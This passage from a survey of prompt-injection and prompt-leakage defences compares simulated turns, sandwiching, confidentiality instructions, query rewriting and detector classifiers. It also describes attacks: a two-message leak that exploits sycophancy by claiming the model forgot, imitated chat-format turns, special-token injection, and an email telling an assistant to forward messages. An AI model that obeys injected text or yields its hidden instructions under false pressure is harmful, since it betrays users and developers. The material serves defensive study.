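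Simulated turns seem to matter more in the direct test, where they reduced the ASR on Llama 3 to 5.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ignore variant. But they also use different words, including an explicit report of an attack. Chen and colleagues didn't test the same words in a single turn, so the role markers may account for only part of the difference. The comparison also leaves out BIPIA's dialogue-turn defence.

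One of their ablations resembles BIPIA's arrangement. They deleted the first copy of the instruction, which an application might want to do if the instruction is long. On Llama 3 in the direct test, the average ASR stayed at about 5% with simulated turns but rose from 30% to 49% with sandwiching.

Interleaved marks did much worse here than in the tests by Hines and colleagues. The use of small open models can't fully explain this, because on GPT-3.5 the marks only cut the average attack success rate in the direct test from 58% to 30%. Scoring probably accounts for some of the difference. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it completely replaced the user's task, so a reply containing both a proper summary and the attacker's keyword counted as a failed attack.

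Chen and colleagues also compared the ignore variant with StruQ, a fine-tuning method, on Llama 3. A model fine-tuned with StruQ on ignore-type attacks still followed 36% of injections that used a fake answer, compared with 0.1% for the ignore variant. StruQ's training hadn't included fake answers, whereas the BIPIA study tested its fine-tuned models only on a way of inserting instructions that was familiar from training.

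On closed models, the researchers couldn't change the conversation template, so they tested only the ignore and fake-answer variants, and only against direct injection. On GPT-4o, both variants kept the attack success rate at about 7% or lower for every attack. The rate ranged from 63% to 100% without a defence and from 6% to 38% with sandwiching.

An API customer could probably build the simulated turns anyway. Microsoft's documentation describes the input to the Chat Completions API as a list of messages, each with a role. An application could therefore add an assistant message the model never wrote, if the provider accepts it. But Chen and colleagues' results don't show how well this would work.

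### The effect on ordinary tasks

Without an attack, simulated turns raised accuracy on the question-answering task by 0.8 to 3.4 points on the three open models. Sandwiching produced similar gains, so the benefit probably comes from repeating the question just before the model starts its answer. Accuracy on a sentiment task rose by about a point. Time per question increased by 19% on Llama 3 and hardly changed on the other two models.

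The question-answering test only checked whether the reply contained the correct answer, so it would not have penalised a model that also told the user about an attack that never happened. Such false reports could seriously annoy users of a real email assistant.

Repeating instructions may also reduce performance more in agents. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested sandwiching, which repeats the request after the data, on two newer open models, Gemma 4 12B and Nemotron 3 Nano. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool use without attacks, it lowered Gemma's score from 57 to 33 and Nemotron's from 30 to 19. The drops on other benchmarks were mostly smaller. Simulated turns also repeat the request after the data, so they could cause the same problem.

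The protection was modest too. Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, sandwiching lowered the attack success rate from 39.5% to 34.1% on Gemma and from 11.7% to 6.3% on Nemotron. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Nemotron and slightly raised the rate on Gemma. In adaptive tests of both methods, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured rates of 20% to 38% in *MetaPI*, and Nasr and colleagues exceeded 95%.

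### A turn is a convention

Simulated turns work because the model cannot verify who wrote a turn. It continues the conversation as if it had written the assistant's report and the user had sent the confirmation, though both were fabricated. An attacker who can make part of an email look like a new turn exploits the same weakness.

According to OpenAI's guide to the format of its gpt-oss models, each message consists of a special token, the name of a role, another special token, the text, and a token that marks the end. If instructions conflict, the model is supposed to rank the roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The supplier's email would normally arrive as a tool result, which ranks lowest, while the simulated confirmation ranks as a user message.

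The model learns this ranking in training, but nothing enforces it, whereas an operating system can block a program from opening a file, whatever the program contains.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that role markers often have little influence. On four open models, user-style text inside tool tags still got an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool output. When they deleted all the role tags from a conversation in a case study on gpt-oss-20B, the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning at 83%, down from 85%. The words in a simulated turn may therefore matter more than its label, which would help explain why the ignore variant did so well without one.

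Hines and colleagues compare prompt injection to a weakness in early telephone networks, which sent control signals over the same line as callers' voices. Using different frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people learned to imitate the control tones and make free calls. Later networks moved the signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like a similar separation in language models, but see no straightforward way to build it with current architectures.

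Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who could imitate the model's own conversation format. Without a defence, the attack success rate was at least 98% on all three open models. It was 53% to 68% with sandwiching and 100% with interleaved marks. Simulated turns lowered it to 2% on Llama 3, 8% on Qwen2 and 17% on Llama 3.1. In 2025, Chang, Jun and Lee (cited by Ye and colleagues) used imitated chat formatting against agents, so external content that imitates this formatting can weaken defences that rely on turns.

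### What the provider's handling of role markers changes

How much an attacker can imitate depends partly on the software that builds the token sequence. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that some tokenizers convert marker-like text in their input into real special tokens. Karpathy considered the resulting security holes equivalent to SQL injection. In the mailbox example, the supplier's email could then contain a real turn boundary, which the model could not distinguish from one the application added.

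With an API, the provider usually adds the turn markers. OpenAI tells developers who reach gpt-oss through an API that they don't have to handle the format. If the provider also removes marker-like text from messages, or encodes it as ordinary characters, an attacker can't create a real turn boundary from inside an email. Chen and colleagues assume that providers typically filter such text, so they consider their format-imitating attack very unlikely in practice.

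Simulated turns have an advantage over plain delimiters because an attacker can only write text that resembles the real turns the application creates. But filtering can't remove a sentence that merely sounds like the user. A developer who runs an open-weight model without a provider also has to make sure external content can't produce real turn markers.

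## Combined prompt defences against leakage over several turns

A user can ask an application for its hidden instructions, and ask again if the model doesn't provide them. The BIPIA tests ended after one reply, so they can't show whether a defence still works after a second request. Agarwal and colleagues, at Salesforce, added a follow-up message and compared seven black-box defences, separately and together. They ran the tests in March 2024 and published the results that November as *Prompt Leakage effect and mitigation strategies for multi-turn LLM Applications*. They cite Intention Analysis as an existing defence but didn't test it.

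### The application and the two messages

The simulated application answers questions using retrieved documents. Its prompt contains the developer's instructions, the two documents most relevant to the question, and the user's message. The researchers took 200 documents from each of four domains: news, law, medicine and finance. They cut each document to about 100 words and had GPT-4 write a question about it.

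Here the user is the attacker. In the first message, the user asks an ordinary question and also requests the text of the prompt, presenting this as a record-keeping task. In the follow-up, the user claims that the model forgot to provide the text and asks for it again. The researchers expected the claim to work because language models often give in when a user tells them they have made a mistake, a tendency known as sycophancy.

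A reply could leak the instructions, the documents, both or neither, and any leak counted as a successful attack. To detect leaks, a program found the longest sequence of words that appeared in the same order in the prompt and the reply, allowing gaps. If this sequence covered at least 90% of the instructions or documents, the program recorded a leak.

The researchers compared the program's results with human judgements on 100 replies to each message. The program found every leak, but only 64% of the replies it flagged after the first message were real leaks, compared with 96% after the follow-up. False alarms raise the measured leakage, so the first-message rates are more likely to be too high, and the real jump between the two messages may be larger than reported. The researchers say instead that the low precision probably led them to underestimate leakage.

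### Leakage without a defence

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for each message. The first seven models are closed and the last three are open.

| Model | First message | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3 | 27.1 | 99.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 19.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.6 | 99.9 |
| Command-XL | 10.2 | 98.0 |
| Command-R | 13.6 | 97.5 |
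| Mistral 7B | 18.8 | 97.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 22.6 | 96.1 |

The average leakage rate across all ten models was 17.7% for the first message and 86.2% for the follow-up. GPT-4 would have seemed by far the safest model in a test of only the first message, but it leaked in almost every follow-up.

Gemini had the lowest rate on the follow-up, though its rate ranged from 3% on medical questions to 96.5% on news. The provider's filters blocked some of the medical requests, which probably explains part of that range.

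After the first message, closed models leaked documents more often than instructions (13.4% of replies versus 10.4%). After the follow-up, they leaked both in 67.9% of replies. The harm depends on the application, because many products already show users the documents behind an answer, while others retrieve documents that the user should never see in full.

### Why the follow-up worked

The researchers tried several versions of the attack on a smaller set of questions. The table gives the ASR for the second message.

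| First message | Second message | GPT-4 | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Claim that the model forgot | 0.5 | 21.0 |
| Question only | Claim and request | 46.0 | 57.5 |
| Question and request | Request only | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Question and request | Claim and request | 100.0 | 86.5 |

Repeating the request alone had a large effect, and adding the claim nearly doubled the average again. The claim also worked better when the first message had contained a request. In that case the claim was partly true, since the model had usually left a request unanswered.

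Some of the jump in leakage may have nothing to do with pressure. When the first message failed, the model typically answered the ordinary question and ignored the rest. The follow-up contains no ordinary question, so the model can't do the same there. Including a new question about the documents in the follow-up would have helped separate this effect from that of pressure.

### The seven defences

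Four of the defences are similar to ones that other researchers had used against injection:

- *In-context examples* show the model two questions with their documents and answers. They demonstrate the ordinary task, whereas the BIPIA examples also showed a model ignoring planted instructions.
- *Dialogue turns* put the developer's instructions in an earlier turn than the user's message.
- *Sandwiching* puts the user's message between two parts of the developer's instructions.
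- *XML tags* label the instructions, the documents and the user's message.

The other three are a confidentiality instruction, structured output and query rewriting. The confidentiality instruction tells the model that everything in the prompt is sensitive and gives it a polite refusal for anyone who asks for the contents. Structured output makes the model reply in a fixed JSON format, which leaves less room for irrelevant text.

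Query rewriting uses a second model, here GPT-3.5, to rewrite each message before the main model receives it. The rewriter has to turn the message into a concise question in the relevant domain and correct any errors.

The paper gives the effects as changes in percentage points. Subtracting these from the published averages gives the following ASRs:

| Defence | Closed: first | Closed: follow-up | Open: first | Open: follow-up |
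|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 82.2 | 18.9 | 92.7 |
| In-context examples | 18.7 | 73.6 | 36.5 | 82.5 |
| Confidentiality instruction | 11.5 | 32.0 | 18.5 | 97.3 |
| Dialogue turns | 11.9 | 74.7 | 14.5 | 85.3 |
| Sandwiching | 7.6 | 76.2 | 9.8 | 95.5 |
| XML tags | 22.6 | 85.6 | 21.0 | 97.5 |
| These five together | 3.5 | 30.2 | 4.3 | 93.7 |
| Structured output | 4.1 | 67.8 | 7.3 | 64.5 |
| Query rewriting | 0.3 | 49.8 | 1.3 | 84.8 |
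| All seven together | 0.0 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 59.8 |

The reported averages differ slightly from those calculated from the results for individual models. For example, the results for the seven closed models average 18.5% and 84.7% without a defence. The differences are too small to affect the main comparisons.

In-context examples increased leakage on the first message, most of all on Llama 2, where the ASR rose by 36 points. The researchers attribute the increase to leaks of the examples themselves, which they counted as leaked documents. A developer who put real customer records in the examples would risk leaking those records too.

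XML tags also slightly increased leakage on average. The attacker here wants the model to copy text, and a model can copy labelled text as easily as unlabelled text, even though the labels may help it distinguish the parts of a prompt.

### Good results that disappear at the follow-up

Query rewriting almost eliminated leakage on the first message. The rewriter kept the ordinary question and dropped the request for the prompt, which had nothing to do with news or medicine. But the follow-up message contained only the attack, so the rewriter usually turned it into a politer request for the same text. Half of these follow-up attacks still succeeded on closed models.

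This suggests that the rewriter only needs to drop anything that doesn't look like part of a question in the domain, and doesn't need to recognise an attack in the first message. This could also remove legitimate requests, such as for a shorter answer or a translation. Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure the quality of ordinary answers with any of their defences, so the size of this problem is unclear.

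Sandwiching also reduced leakage on the first message, by about half on both closed and open models. On the follow-up, it reduced the attack success rate by only 6 points on closed models and slightly increased it on open ones.

By contrast, the confidentiality instruction cut leakage on closed models by only about a third against the first message, but it was the best single defence against the follow-up. Anyone testing only a single turn would therefore have chosen the wrong defence and overstated how safe the application was.

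Even this result depends on the model. The instruction cut follow-up leakage from 99.9% to 3.5% on GPT-4 and from 84.6% to 0.5% on GPT-3.5, but only from 98% to 92% on Command-XL.

### What combining the defences adds

Against the follow-up attack, the first five defences together were barely better than the confidentiality instruction alone, with leakage rates of 30.2% and 32.0% on closed models. Adding structured output and query rewriting lowered the rate to 5.3%.

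That is lower than one would expect if the layers worked independently. The five prompt changes leave 30.2/82.2 of the original leakage, structured output leaves 67.8/82.2, and rewriting leaves 49.8/82.2. Multiplying these fractions by the original rate gives

82.2% × (30.2/82.2) × (67.8/82.2) × (49.8/82.2) ≈ 15%

Rewriting and the confidentiality instruction probably work better together because they deal with different parts of the attack. The rewriter often removes the accusation and leaves a plain request, which the model has been instructed to refuse. Without that instruction, nothing specifically directs the model to refuse the request. Claude 1.3 leaked in 92.5% of follow-ups with rewriting alone, 28.4% with the five prompt changes, and 0.4% with all the defences combined.

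On open models the same calculation predicts 60%, and the observed figure is 59.8%. This fits the explanation, because the confidentiality instruction didn't work on those models, so rewriting had no effect to reinforce.

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test the confidentiality instruction and query rewriting as a pair. Such a test would show how much of the benefit of all seven defences comes from these two, which add about 100 tokens per query compared with more than 400 for the full set. Rewriting also makes the user wait for another model call.

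### Closed and open models

With all seven defences, the follow-up succeeded at most 9.9% of the time on any closed model, but between 48.5% and 66% on the three open ones. This difference does not necessarily mean that open models are inherently harder to protect.

Phi-3-mini, a small open model from the researchers' separate fine-tuning experiment, is a clear counterexample. It leaked in 95.5% of follow-ups without a defence and in 0.2% with all the defences. The researchers think Microsoft's safety training made it better at following the defences' instructions. Whether a model obeys the developer's confidentiality rule under pressure probably matters more than whether its weights are public.

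The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3-mini to refuse more than 1,300 requests for hidden information, but this didn't help. Without the other defences, the model still leaked in 97.2% of follow-ups. They suggest the training set may have been too small, or the attacks may look too harmless for the model to recognise.

### Tests on newer models

The models in the study are now several generations old. The closest thing to a replication is *Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested five of the same defences on four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The attacker in these tests tries to extract private examples from the prompt. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100 for how closely the model's replies matched a reference text. A good defence scores low on malicious queries and high on ordinary ones.

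| Defence | Malicious queries | Ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.29 | 43.36 |
| Confidentiality instruction | 49.15 | 35.23 |
| Dialogue turns | 58.76 | 35.34 |
| Sandwiching | 48.61 | 31.32 |
| XML tags | 60.97 | 40.54 |
| Query rewriting | 49.56 | 33.15 |

None of the five defences reduced average leakage, and all of them made ordinary answers worse. Their effect on leakage varied widely between models. For example, the confidentiality instruction lowered the leakage score from 46 to 26 on Qwen 2.5 but raised it from 30 to 60 on Llama 3.1.

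Fu and colleagues were promoting a competing method that reads the model's internal activations, and they describe no follow-up like the one in the 2024 study. Still, their results support the finding that these defences are unreliable on open models. Fu and colleagues also measured usefulness, which Agarwal and colleagues did not.

The confidentiality instruction worked better in another of Fu and colleagues' tests, where one user asks for information from an earlier conversation. It cut average leakage from 28.8% to 12.8%, though leakage barely changed on Llama 3.1. They think these requests are easier to refuse because their purpose is obvious.

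The most relevant evidence for closed models comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* by Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. They put three secrets, such as a database access code, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off its safety filters. A second model then wrote attacks in rounds of ten and revised them based on the results.

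Each prompt defence, including security rules, delimiters and sandwiching, failed when used alone. The strongest, a version of sandwiching, failed after 277 rounds. A combination of prompt defences and input screening did much better. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.30. So the attacker got some fragments of the prompt but none of the secrets. This supports the 2024 finding that combining defences can help a lot.

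Deep and colleagues are more enthusiastic about an output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. They recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on configurations with the filter. But the test partly guarantees this result, because the scoring program also looks for exact text. They acknowledge that the program would miss a secret the model had paraphrased or encoded.

Newer models still need some protection. Without a defence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both revealed all three secrets, though Claude took much longer. The researchers tested these two models only without defences, and they didn't test attacks that build up over a conversation, so it is unclear whether the combined defences would protect these models against a follow-up like Agarwal and colleagues'.

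### Leakage from deployed applications

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the system prompts of 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and succeeded with 1,064 (89%). About 52% of the leaked prompts contained an instruction not to reveal the prompt.

That percentage alone doesn't show how well such instructions work, since the researchers couldn't read the prompts that didn't leak. But it does allow a rough lower bound on the leak rate among applications with an instruction. About 553 applications leaked despite having one. Even if all 136 that didn't leak had one too, the leak rate would still be about 80% (553 out of 689).

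Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation from experiments on three small open models. In successful attacks, the model attended more to the attacker's message and less to the defensive instruction, from the first token of its reply. This is a correlation, and they didn't study follow-up messages. Their remedy inserts trained vectors into the model's input, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

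The system in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead judges the conversation as a whole. It links each message to the most similar earlier one and looks for patterns typical of repeated extraction attempts. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary traffic, it caught at least 91% of the attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of the benign ones. But it needs some earlier messages before it can find a pattern, and the attack in the 2024 study takes only two messages. Against an attack that short, the system would probably depend on its other component, which checks each message separately.

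### Why the results may not carry over to indirect injection

The attacker in these studies talks to the model directly and can respond to its answers. In the mailbox example, whoever wrote the hostile sentence in the supplier's email normally doesn't see the assistant's reply. They can send more emails, but can't easily tell the assistant in the same conversation that it forgot something. Follow-up pressure therefore mainly tests defences against direct attacks.

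Query rewriting would also change the wrong text, because it would rewrite the user's harmless request for a summary while the hostile sentence reached the model in the email. Similarly, Nayan and colleagues exclude attacks that arrive through retrieved documents because their system receives only the user's messages.

The confidentiality instruction could transfer better to attacks in which an email tries to steal information, since a similar warning worked well in the Gemini tests by Shi and colleagues. But if the assistant sent private data through a tool, a program that checks only its reply to the user would not detect the leak.

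Methods designed for injection can have the same trouble with leakage. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, on requests for the system prompt, and it caught only 38.3% of them. DataSentinel looks for text that hijacks the model's task, but a user can ask to see the instructions without trying to replace them.

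## Detector models placed in front of a model API

Applications can put DataSentinel and many other detectors in front of any model API because these detectors don't change the prompt and need no access to the protected model.

### One email through the gateway

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a gateway. The detector scores untrusted text, and the gateway compares the score with a threshold, then either blocks the text or forwards it unchanged. The detector keeps no record of earlier texts and gets no feedback on what the model does with forwarded text.

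Suppose the supplier's email is 2,000 tokens long. Several common detectors accept at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 English words, so the application splits the email into four chunks and scores each one from 0 to 1. In sample code from Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation, a harmless greeting scores 0.001 and a message telling the model to ignore its instructions scores 1.000. If the threshold is 0.5 and the chunk with the hostile sentence scores 0.9, the application treats the whole email as an injection, even if the other three chunks score close to zero.

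The application can then withhold the email, warn the user, or log the alert and forward the email anyway. Withholding is the safest choice, but the user doesn't find out about the late delivery. Shire and Kim point out that a block is also harder to recover from than a refusal by the model, because the user can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing, whereas blocked text never reaches the model.

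Detectors can also miss injections in long texts. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which describes the security company's free detector, cuts off input after 512 tokens. If a developer copied this code without adding a step to split the text, the detector would check only the first quarter of the email, but the application would send the whole email to the model, including the hostile sentence near the end.

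Splitting avoids this, but every extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector flags a share f of benign chunks, and its errors are independent, the chance of flagging a benign text with n chunks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false positive rate of 1% per chunk, a document split into ten chunks has almost a 10% chance of a false alarm. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, split long texts into chunks for several detectors and flagged a text if any chunk was flagged. The detector InjecGuard flagged at most 2% of the clean texts in four datasets of short texts, but 13% and 33% in two datasets of long documents. An injection can also be split between two chunks. Overlapping the chunks helps with this, but increases their number.

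### Users' messages and tool results

An application can screen what the user types, what its tools return, or both, but tool output needs a stricter filter. Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a catalogue entry for the first version of Meta's detector, explains that developers usually want to give users some freedom and block only explicit violations. The third-party content that tools return shouldn't contain anything that reads like a prompt, and an injection there can harm the user.

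The first Prompt Guard had two labels: "jailbreak" for explicit violations, and "injection" for any text that might cause the model to follow an unintended instruction. An application would check users' messages only for jailbreaks, and external content for both.

In either case, the application should not send the detector the whole assembled prompt, because the developer's own instructions look a lot like an injection. Protect AI advises against scanning system prompts with its detector because they cause false positives.

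But separating out the external content removes information the detector might need. If a supplier's email asks the assistant to confirm a delivery date, whether the assistant should do so depends on what the user asked for, which the detector can't determine from the email alone.

A detector may also need earlier messages to recognise an attack. In the leakage study by Agarwal and colleagues, the attacker's second message claimed that the model had forgotten something. A detector that received only this message might classify it as an ordinary complaint. An attacker could also spread an instruction over several emails that each look harmless.

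A detector's alert suggests that someone may have tried to attack the assistant, but the detector cannot determine whether the model would have obeyed. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) treat the presence of an injection and its success as separate events. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two recent open models, and only 800 succeeded on one and 569 on the other.

### Small fine-tuned classifiers

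The detectors that need the least compute are small classifiers, often built on DeBERTa, a family of Microsoft models that process text but don't generate it. Developers fine-tune these classifiers on texts labelled as benign or hostile.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* has two current versions, one with 86 million parameters and one with 22 million. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the larger version takes about 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller takes about 19. Meta tested both in eight languages, but the smaller one is noticeably worse outside English because its base model had no multilingual training.

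Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the separate "injection" label because it found that objective "too broad to be useful". This is understandable, since so much ordinary mail contains instructions, but the remaining definition may miss the hostile sentence in the supplier's email, which is an instruction to forward some messages and doesn't mention earlier instructions.

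Hand-written patterns also have this gap. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, found that they caught about 92% of attacks that openly override instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones without the usual keywords.

Meta's results also show that AUC, a common summary of a detector's accuracy, can be misleading. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign text. On Meta's private English jailbreak benchmark, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 had 0.998. But with the threshold set so that each flagged 1% of benign texts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. A few benign texts with very high scores hardly affect the AUC, but to avoid flagging them, the developer has to set the threshold above the scores of most attacks.

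Meta attributes the improvement to a training change that penalises extreme confidence about benign examples. The benchmark covers direct jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about the mailbox attack. On AgentDojo, which tests indirect injection, Meta reports that the 86M version prevented 81.2% of attacks with a 3% loss in utility, compared with 22.2% for Protect AI's detector. AgentDojo's stock attacks often use conspicuous phrases, such as a command to ignore previous instructions, which fit Prompt Guard 2's definition of an attack.

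A threshold that gives 1% false positives on Meta's benchmark may give a very different rate on a company's own mail. Retraining the same detector can also change the best threshold. When Shire and Kim trained one DeBERTa classifier five times with different random seeds, the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A developer should therefore choose the threshold on a sample of the application's traffic and check it again after every update.

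Protect AI's detector works only in English and doesn't detect jailbreaks. On data from the collection used to develop it, 0.08% of its alarms were false. On 20,000 prompts from other datasets, it caught 99.7% of injections, but 8.4% of its alarms were false.

Even the second figure overstates how precise the detector would be in a real product, because about half of those 20,000 prompts were injections. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 920 of roughly 9,900 benign prompts, a false positive rate of around 9%.

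### Asking a general model to find the injection

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general language model as the detector, without special training. The application asks this model whether a text contains an injection and, if so, has it copy out the injected part. A program then deletes that part and sends the rest to the agent, which can still summarise the news about the late delivery.

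Because the model may change spacing or punctuation when it copies, the program searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. But if the first copied word also appears earlier in the email, the match could start there, and the program would delete legitimate text along with the injection.

PromptArmor was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The table gives percentage rates for PromptArmor with four different detecting models and for two other detectors. Each figure is an average over four fixed types of attack, except the attack success rate, for which an attacker's goal counts as achieved if any of the four worked.

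| Detector | False positives | False negatives | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3 | 54.5 |
| PromptArmor, GPT-3.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 51.4 | 6.8 |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.23 | 68.7 | 0.5 |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| PromptArmor, o4-mini | 0.34 | 0.47 | 76.4 | 0.1 |
| Protect AI | 28.4 | 22.0 | 29.7 | 18.9 |
| DataSentinel | 0.10 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 38.6 |

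More than half of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 when it was used as an agent, but it missed almost none of the injections when it was used as a detector. It can evidently recognise an injection when that is its only task and still follow one while doing other work. This fits the *BrowseSafe++* results on models that flag an injection and then follow it.

The utility column shows the effect of false alarms. With Protect AI's detector, the agent completed fewer than half as many of its users' tasks as it did with no defence. With three of the four PromptArmor models, it completed more than with no defence, because removing the injection let it continue with the user's task.

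Detection accuracy depends heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 had not learned what "prompt injection" meant, and missed 60% of injections. Adding a definition to the prompt cut its misses to 15.7%, but raised its false positive rate from 0.06% to 11.2%. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean texts. With its reasoning mode on, it missed 76% of injections instead. The version with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors of either kind.

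These near-perfect results come from one benchmark with a few stock attacks. PromptArmor missed 46% of injections on average across the eight datasets that Zou and colleagues used. Like PromptSleuth's checking model, the detecting model reads the attacker's text and could be influenced by it.

Using a large model as the detector is slow. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports that GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds to classify a text, while classifiers based on DeBERTa took about 15 milliseconds. An application can hide some of this delay by running the detector and the protected model at the same time. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) notes that this works only if the application doesn't change anything before the detector finishes. An assistant that writes a summary could hold it back until then, but an assistant that sends email would have to wait for the detector's result before sending each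 message.

### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection tests how a text affects a model, whereas the detectors described so far classify the text by its content. The application gives a detection model a simple task with a known answer, typically to repeat a secret key, and adds the suspect text after it. If the model repeats the key, the text probably contained no instruction strong enough to override the task. If the key is missing from the reply, the application treats the text as an injection.

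In the mailbox example, a model that reads the supplier's email and starts preparing to forward messages would fail to repeat the key. The application does not have to judge whether the hostile sentence looks suspicious, so this method could in principle catch injections that are politely worded or unlike anything in a training set.

This method can fail because the detection model may repeat the key despite the injection. A well-trained model is better at staying on task, which makes it a worse detector. DataSentinel, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by fine-tuning the detection model to be easier to hijack. Shi, Zhu and colleagues describe the training as a minimax problem, in which the attacks adapt to evade the detector while the detector learns to catch them. The fine-tuning requires access to the detection model's weights but leaves the model behind the API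 unchanged.

This didn't work well on AgentDojo, where DataSentinel missed nearly half of the injections (see the table above). It rarely raised false alarms there, but its false alarm rate depends on the length of the text. In tests by Zou and colleagues, it flagged no more than 1% of clean texts in four datasets of short texts, but in two datasets of long documents it flagged every text, with or without an injection. A likely reason is that thousands of words of harmless text also make a model lose track of the key.

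### Detectors that read activations

Zou and colleagues' PIShield passes the text through an open model once and applies a simple linear classifier to the internal activations at the last token. Other detectors also use a model's internal state. Some measure how much attention the model pays to the user's instruction, while *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the activations indicate a conflict with the developer's rules.

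Since an ordinary API doesn't give customers the protected model's activations, Zou and colleagues suggest running a smaller open model alongside the closed one and reading the smaller model's activations instead. This is possible, but those activations show how the smaller model responds to the email, and can't directly show whether the closed model is about to obey it.

### Hosted detectors and filters the customer can't see

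A company that doesn't want to run a detector can buy access to one through services such as Google Model Armor, Microsoft Prompt Shields and Lakera Guard. Groq also hosts Meta's detector on its own servers, as described on its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* page. Using a hosted detector is simpler than running one, but the model's limits remain. Groq still advises customers to split anything over 512 tokens into segments. It recommends the 86M version for its support of eight languages.

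Calling an outside service takes longer than running a small model locally. In 2024, Li and Liu measured 710 milliseconds per text for Lakera Guard, against about 15 for local classifiers. An agent that reads ten documents one after another would therefore wait about seven extra seconds. The customer also has to send its users' mail to another company. Some businesses can't do that, which is partly why Wu and Maslowski developed their detector to run on local computers.

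Before relying on such a service, a developer needs to know whether it scans tool results as well as users' messages, whether it returns a score or only a verdict, and how it handles text over the size limit. A score lets the developer choose the threshold, whereas a verdict depends on a threshold the provider chose, probably based on other customers' traffic.

Language model providers can also run their own filters, which customers may not be able to see or switch off. Wu and Maslowski mention Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier as one defence built by a model developer. In Agarwal and colleagues' leakage study, a filter run by Gemini's provider blocked some of the medical requests.

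A detector in front of a model complicates any test through the API, because the result describes the model and the detector together. Suppose 6% of attacks succeed. The model might resist the other 94% by itself, or the detector could block 80% of attacks and the model obey 30% of the rest. In the second case, a customer who moved to a platform that offers the same model without the detector would see 30% of attacks succeed.

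The customer's own detector has the same problem. If it catches 80% of injections and its errors are independent of the filter's, it would reduce the 6% to 1.2%, but if it catches only injections that the filter already blocks, it adds nothing. Shire and Kim make a similar point about benchmarks such as BIPIA and AgentDojo, whose attack success rates combine the detector's errors with the model's tendency to follow injected instructions. They therefore test detectors separately, which measures the detectors' errors but not how much harm the missed injections would have done.

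### Why most alerts are false

As the earlier example of 10 injections in 10,000 emails showed, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. If a share π of texts contains an injection, and the detector catches a share d of injections and flags a share f of benign texts, the share of alerts that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With the numbers from that example (π = 0.001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01), a detector raises 90 real alerts and 999 false ones for every 100,000 texts, so only about 8% of its alerts are real.

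The next table gives the share of real alerts for other combinations, still assuming that the detector catches 90% of injections.

| Injections | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Catching more attacks barely changes the share of alerts that are real, but reducing false positives raises it much more. If one input in 1,000 contains an injection, about 9% of Prompt Guard 2's alerts would be real at the 97.5% detection rate and 1% false positive rate that Meta reports. At the same injection rate, if PromptArmor's error rates on AgentDojo held for real mail, 15% of its alerts would be real with GPT-4.1 and 59% with GPT-4o, although both have false positive rates well under 1%. At the 9% false positive rate implied by Protect AI's figures, about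 1% of alerts would be real.

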